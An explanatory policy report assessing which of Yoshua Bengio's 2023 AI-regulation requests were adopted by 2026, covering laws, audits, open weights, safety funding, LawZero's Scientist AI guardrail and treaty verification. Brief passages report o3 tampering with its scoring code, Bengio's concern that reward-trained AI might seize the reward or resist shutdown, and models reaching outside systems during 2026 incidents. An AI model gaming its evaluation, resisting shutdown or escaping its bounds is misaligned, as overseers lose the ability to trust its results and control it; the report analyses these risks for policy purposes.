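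The law took effect on 1 January 2026, one day after the first checking date. It accounts for both American marks that rose during the year. It earns only "partly in force" for documentation because it is a state law and developers need not file anything before they start training. Its incident reports go to officials and are exempt from the state's public records law. Bengio has since joined some 400 scientists in an October letter calling for AI breaches to be made public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

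The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 was tougher than the final law. It prohibited releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". But *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a forum post, pointed out that each developer would still write its own safety protocol and decide what was reasonable, and that nobody could block a release in advance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's, though it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its duties start in January 2027, too late to count here.

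Illinois went further on audits. SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires the leading laboratories to undergo a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois laws ordinarily take effect on the 1 January after they pass, so this one should raise the American score in 2027. This is still less than Bengio asked for, since a company with a weak framework can pass the audit.

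American AI audits are voluntary for now. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

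Bengio has become more specific about what an audit should involve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he co-wrote, argues that published information can't be enough because many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. By its account, even the best current outside assessments lack features that are standard in older industries. Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026) reported that in November 2026 he was still criticising the lack of independent oversight.

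### Europe's binding rules and Canada's lost bill

The AI Act's duties are marked "in force" because they are compulsory across a market that no leading developer wants to leave. A developer above the threshold must register, test its model, secure it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so a code of practice published in July 2025 supplies it. Companies may sign the code or show another way that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to submit a risk framework and a report on each model, and in many cases to bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Bengio was one of the independent experts who led the drafting, so these marks partly reflect his own work.

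The Commission couldn't punish anyone for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, restrict the model's sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to send in experts raises the audit mark to "partly in force", because it allows audits but doesn't routinely require them.

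The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. If the Commission and the courts read this exemption broadly, Europe may have a gap in scrutiny before models are released, which is when Bengio wanted scrutiny to begin.

The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, through an amendment that took effect in July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, but it did not change the computing threshold.

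Canada fell furthest short of what Bengio had hoped for. In his testimony he held up its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as a model of agile lawmaking, in which Parliament would set broad objectives and officials would write and update the detailed rules. Critics in Canada disliked this division of work because it asked legislators to approve a law whose main contents nobody had yet written. The bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, suspended Parliament, and the government has not revived it. The EU took a similar approach with its code of practice, but put the main duties and the threshold in the law itself.

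### Three requests that went into reverse

Meta released the weights of Llama 2 a week before the hearing. Bengio wanted models beyond a critical level of competence to go only to licensed people and organisations. In 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency instead recommended monitoring open models without restricting them, and in July 2025 the Trump administration made it official policy to encourage them. The next month, OpenAI released its first open-weight language model since 2019.

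By then the best open models came from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, so an American rule on who may obtain a model's weights would no longer have been enough to keep powerful models out of circulation.

The EU exempts open models from some of its paperwork requirements, unless they pose systemic risk. This is the closest any large jurisdiction has come to what Bengio asked for, but companies still decide whether to release their models.

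Bengio had asked for strict requirements or bans on reinforcement learning until there was "clear evidence" of its safety. Developers went ahead without that evidence, and since o1 and R1 the technique has been a standard way to train models to reason. His request was awkward to apply because OpenAI had already used a form of reinforcement learning to make ChatGPT polite and helpful. A broad ban would have covered the chatbots of 2023 as well as the later systems he feared.

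His reason for the request has held up better. In December 2023 he warned that a system trained by reward might come to pursue the reward itself. In June 2025 METR found OpenAI's o3 raising its scores on some tasks by tampering with the code that scored it. This is the same kind of failure, but far less serious than his real concern, which was that a system would seize control of the reward from its operators.

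He also wanted limits on what capable systems can do online, and cited AutoGPT, a 2023 program that let a chatbot act on the internet by itself. Companies have since turned that idea into a main product. In October 2024 Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, and three months later OpenAI released an agent that used a web browser. The request looks more sensible now than it did in 2023, because models reached outside systems through an internet connection in the 2026 security incidents. It also looks harder to grant, because people now use agents for work that requires internet access.

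### The case against the requests

Many of Bengio's critics accept that AI is dangerous but think his remedies would make things worse. Licences are the easiest to criticise, because compliance costs a small company about as much as a large one. That favours companies that can already afford lawyers, and once licensed, they have a reason to lobby for stricter requirements. Bengio anticipated this and proposed that a substantial share of the licensed organisations be bound to spread the benefits, through public funding or public-interest goals. That would help against monopoly, but it relies on governments to pay for the competition. A high threshold protects small firms more directly, but it misses models like R1.

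The argument over open weights is more evenly balanced. Researchers can examine an open model's internals, security teams can run it on private data, and countries without a leading laboratory can build on it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the proper measure is marginal risk, meaning how much an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. They found too little research to determine the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

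Bengio replied that nobody can take back a release. In his December 2023 statement he noted that researchers had removed Llama 2's protections for a few hundred dollars, and that once copies are on countless machines, no government can know where they are or what people do with them. He granted that keeping AI closed is also dangerous, since one company could end up with far more power than anyone else. He concluded that a regulator, not the company's chief executive, should weigh the two dangers and decide whether a powerful model may be opened. This position is compatible with the marginal-risk test, since a regulator could apply the test case by case, and would probably have allowed Llama 2's release.

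Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), is that governments can't keep AI capabilities from spreading for long, and that trying to do so concentrates power and leaves everyone exposed when the attempt fails. They would put the effort into resilience, such as fixing software faster and strengthening the defences that an attacker has to get past anyway. The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* introduces their May 2026 essay on the costs of such intervention.

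Bengio agrees with part of this. He wrote in December 2023 that regulation was "unlikely to shield us perfectly", and he had asked for countermeasures from the start. The main disagreement is over whether defenders will have time to adapt. If dangerous capabilities arrive gradually, defenders can learn from small attacks, and restrictions mostly get in their way. If a single model could do irreparable harm before anyone adapts, even a two-year barrier would help a lot. Open models are some months behind the leaders, which suggests that barriers around the leading companies would give defenders only months, unless other countries joined in.

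His December 2023 statement also went beyond his July testimony on the burden of proof. He wanted developers of potentially catastrophic systems to demonstrate safety before full training and again before deployment, as a drug company must for a new medicine, and the regulator to hold an off-switch. The comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks, because a drug trial tests one substance for a stated use, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses and nobody yet knows what evidence would prove one safe. Applied strictly, the rule would work as a ban. Bengio has written that "Uncontrollable AI must never be built", so he might accept a ban on the most dangerous systems.

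## Research funding, defensive laboratories and a treaty

Bengio's remaining requests needed public money or the agreement of other countries. Governments have paid for some safety research and opened several testing institutes. But none has put its institute under multilateral oversight, and no international body inspects AI development. The scores are the same at both checking dates.

| Request | United States | Elsewhere |
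|---|---|---|
| More public money for safety research | Partly in force | Partly in force |
| Safety spending equal to capability spending | Not adopted | Not adopted |
| Secure laboratories working on countermeasures | Partly in force | Partly in force |
| Multilateral oversight of those laboratories | Not adopted | Not adopted |
| A worldwide treaty on AI safety | Not adopted | Not adopted |
| A UN agency like the nuclear one | Not adopted | Not adopted |

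### How far spending is from parity

Nobody publishes a reliable total for safety spending, partly because companies rarely say what their safety teams cost, but a headcount gives a rough idea. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety, about 600 of them in technical research and the rest in governance and similar work. The count misses many academics who work on safety part of the time. If each person cost $1 million a year, including computing, the total would be $1.1 billion. A million dollars per person is generous for a non-profit, though perhaps not for a leading company.

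Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put worldwide corporate investment in AI at $252 billion in 2024, about 230 times as much. But that figure includes company takeovers and money for businesses that merely use AI, so it overstates what goes into making AI more capable. Research budgets are a fairer comparison. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. At that rate, it was spending about twelve times as much as the whole safety field, though some of its budget went to safety.

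Bengio soon asked for less. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), he, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They described this as comparable to spending on capabilities, but if the other two-thirds goes to capabilities, safety gets half as much. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. If funding were split in the same proportions, safety's share would have to grow 11 to 33 times to reach a third. The real gap is probably wider, because training a large model costs far more than writing most papers.

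Three weeks before the hearing, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to that share.

Public budgets are uneven too. Canada's half of a new grant to LawZero, Bengio's laboratory, is worth up to C$150 million, or 7.5% of the C$2 billion that the Government of Canada (2025) was allocating to AI computing for companies and researchers. Germany's half, about €100 million, is much closer to the €125 million that its innovation agency, SPRIND (2026), is offering to new European AI laboratories. But both comparisons set the grant against a single programme, and neither country's total spending on safety comes close to its total spending on AI development.

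### Government institutes

Bengio wanted a network of laboratories in several countries, led by bodies that were "ideally non-profit and non-governmental". He wanted many laboratories so that researchers would try different ideas and the network would survive if any one laboratory failed or was captured. He suggested starting with a small group of allies, such as the G7 or the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

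Bengio praised Britain's £100 million task force as a good way to begin. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff test leading models, often before release, and study ways to keep them under control. The United States also announced its own institute in November 2023, with about $10 million in initial funding. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety".

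| What Bengio asked for | British institute | American centre | LawZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of government | No | No | Yes, though governments fund it |
| Works with security agencies | Yes | Yes | Not known |
| Develops defences | Some | Little; mostly tests | Yes |
| Multilateral oversight | No | No | No |

Both governments deserve some credit for countermeasures, though testing a model for dangerous abilities is only a first step towards defending against it. A better example of a countermeasure is the two-year contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran until August 2025. Teams built AI systems that found and repaired flaws in widely used software without human help. This is close to what Bengio had in mind, because the repairs protect people no matter who the attacker is.

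In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed a network of such institutes. It includes every Five Eyes country except New Zealand, and every G7 country either directly or through the EU, which is roughly the membership Bengio had suggested. Germany now has a national centre, listed by the OECD as AISI Deutschland, for evaluating the most capable models. Network members compare methods and run joint tests, but they can't audit each other. In December 2025 they replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

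Bengio wanted multilateral oversight because a government that controls a powerful defensive laboratory could turn its work into a weapon. The current institutes are too small for that to be much of a danger, but it would become one if governments funded them on the scale he asked for.

### LawZero and Scientist AI

LawZero comes closer to the kind of organisation Bengio described. He launched it in Montreal in June 2025 with about C$40 million from donors, and it remains a non-profit. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed "up to" C$300 million, so the C$300 million in news reports is a maximum. The two governments had named its work as a possible area of cooperation in February 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

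The German money will support research at a new German site, as the digital ministry explained in Unternehmen-Heute's *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reported plans for a Berlin office and dedicated computing in Canada. The funding gives the two governments influence, but it does not appear to come with multilateral oversight, in which an international body would set the laboratory's rules and audit its work.

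The lack of an outside auditor matters more because Bengio has several roles in this small field. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, points out that Bengio chairs a report commissioned by the British government, sits on the advisory board of a British-led research fund, and leads a LawZero project that the fund supports. In April 2025 the British government also gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed, but objects that nobody has shown who oversees the roles in combination. Bengio's own 2023 proposal for outside audits of the laboratories would partly address this objection.

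LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, a system without goals. It would therefore lack the reason to resist being switched off that Bengio had warned senators about. It would only estimate how likely something is to be true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio co-wrote, divides the system into two parts. The first proposes theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability. The second uses those theories to answer questions and includes the uncertainty in its answers.

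Its first job would be to act as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it would estimate the chance that an agent's next action causes harm and block the action if that chance is too high. The calculation is an average over theories:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose an agent proposes changing a setting on a server. Scientist AI assigns 95% probability to a theory under which the change is routine and has a 0.1% chance of doing harm. It assigns the other 5% to a theory under which the change lets intruders in, with a 60% chance of harm. The overall chance of harm is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.6, or about 3%. A guardrail that blocks anything above 1% would stop the change, but a system that used only the most likely theory would allow it.

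Nobody can list every theory about the real world, so a neural network has to approximate the sum. If it overlooks the theory that predicts the action is dangerous, the guardrail will rate the action as safe with high confidence, most likely in the unfamiliar situations where people need it most. Strict thresholds would also block a lot of harmless work, and companies might then loosen them.

Results so far are modest. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues derived limits on the chance of harm under simplifying assumptions and tested them on a toy problem in which some choices set off an explosion. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported that by July 2026 LawZero had a formal safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. LawZero plans to demonstrate its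 first working products in 2027.

A successful guardrail could stop a careless company's agent from doing damage, but a criminal running an open model could leave it out. It would therefore meet only part of Bengio's request for countermeasures, which included defences against such criminals.

### A treaty and an inspectorate

International talks about AI have multiplied since 2023. Only the Council of Europe's convention legally binds the states that join it, and none of these efforts involves inspecting models or data centres.

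| Effort | Binding? | Inspects? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | On states that ratify it | No | Sets principles on rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| UN scientific panel | No | No | Reports on the evidence |
| UN global dialogue | No | No | Brings governments together to talk |
| AI summits | No | No | Produce declarations and company pledges |
| International AI Safety Report | No | No | Reviews research on AI's risks |
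| US–China talks, 2026 | No published terms | No | Set up a dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| Guterres's call for a risk framework | No | No | Appeals to governments |

The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. It had not taken effect by the end of 2025. Even with enough ratifications, it would differ from the treaty Bengio wanted. It leaves out national defence, sets no limit on what anyone may build, and lets each state decide how to apply its principles to private companies, which build nearly all of the most capable models.

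The UN General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, and the United States voted against their appointment in February 2026. The panel's reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has since called for international coordination on AI and a framework for its risks, but he has no power to impose either.

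At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, China and the United States signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The report gives governments a shared account of the evidence and deliberately recommends no policies. It may be the summits' most useful result, because countries that disagree about the facts are unlikely to agree on limits. But it does not create a body to carry out inspections, and later summits shifted towards investment and economic benefits. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025.

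The US–China talks matter most, since the two countries have nearly all the leading laboratories. In September 2026 Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reported that they would also have a channel for AI incidents. In November President Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included this.

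### Would rivals accept limits?

Critics of a treaty argue that no great power will slow down while a rival might be cheating. Nuclear inspectors can check for cheating because uranium and plutonium are physical materials. A state declares what it holds, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare the declaration with their own measurements, using seals and cameras between visits. AI is harder to inspect because a trained model is a file that anyone can copy, and training software looks much the same whether it produces a harmless chatbot or a dangerous agent.

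Another weakness in the comparison is more awkward for Bengio. The IAEA's inspections are compulsory only for countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, open only the civilian sites they choose. An AI agency built on the same lines could compel inspections in other countries but not in the United States and China, which have the most capable models.

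Bengio proposed verifying compliance by monitoring computing hardware. Very large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. His testimony linked to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which describes how inspection could work. Chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to check whether the recorded run would produce those snapshots. Governments would also track who bought the chips, to prevent anyone from hiding a large cluster.

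This could detect a huge secret training run but not a small one, and efficient models such as DeepSeek's R1 have shown how much a developer can do with less computation. It also could not recall copies of models that are already public. Such a treaty would therefore delay frontier development, and its computing limit would have to fall as methods improved.

Bengio proposed using "the pressure of commercial barriers" on countries that refuse to join. Members would restrict trade with countries that failed to meet minimum standards. That might work on a middle-sized economy, but it would be much less effective against the United States or China, and a trade war between them could end the cooperation the treaty needs.

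His stronger argument is that rivals share the danger, because if nobody can control a sufficiently capable system, the country that builds it first is at risk along with everyone else. In an AFP interview, published in The Korea Times as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he called AI "an international challenge, a bit like nuclear weapons". A shared danger gives governments a reason to cooperate only if they believe it is real. Two days before the LawZero announcement, Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and a year earlier his science adviser had told the UN that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Trump's talk of guardrails in November suggests that the position may be softening.

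Bengio also planned for the possibility that some countries would refuse to join a treaty or would cheat on it. Defensive laboratories can start work without a rival's consent, and a software fix helps even if the attacker has not signed a treaty. The low funding for countermeasures is therefore harder to excuse than the lack of a treaty, since any of these governments could have paid for more of the work alone.
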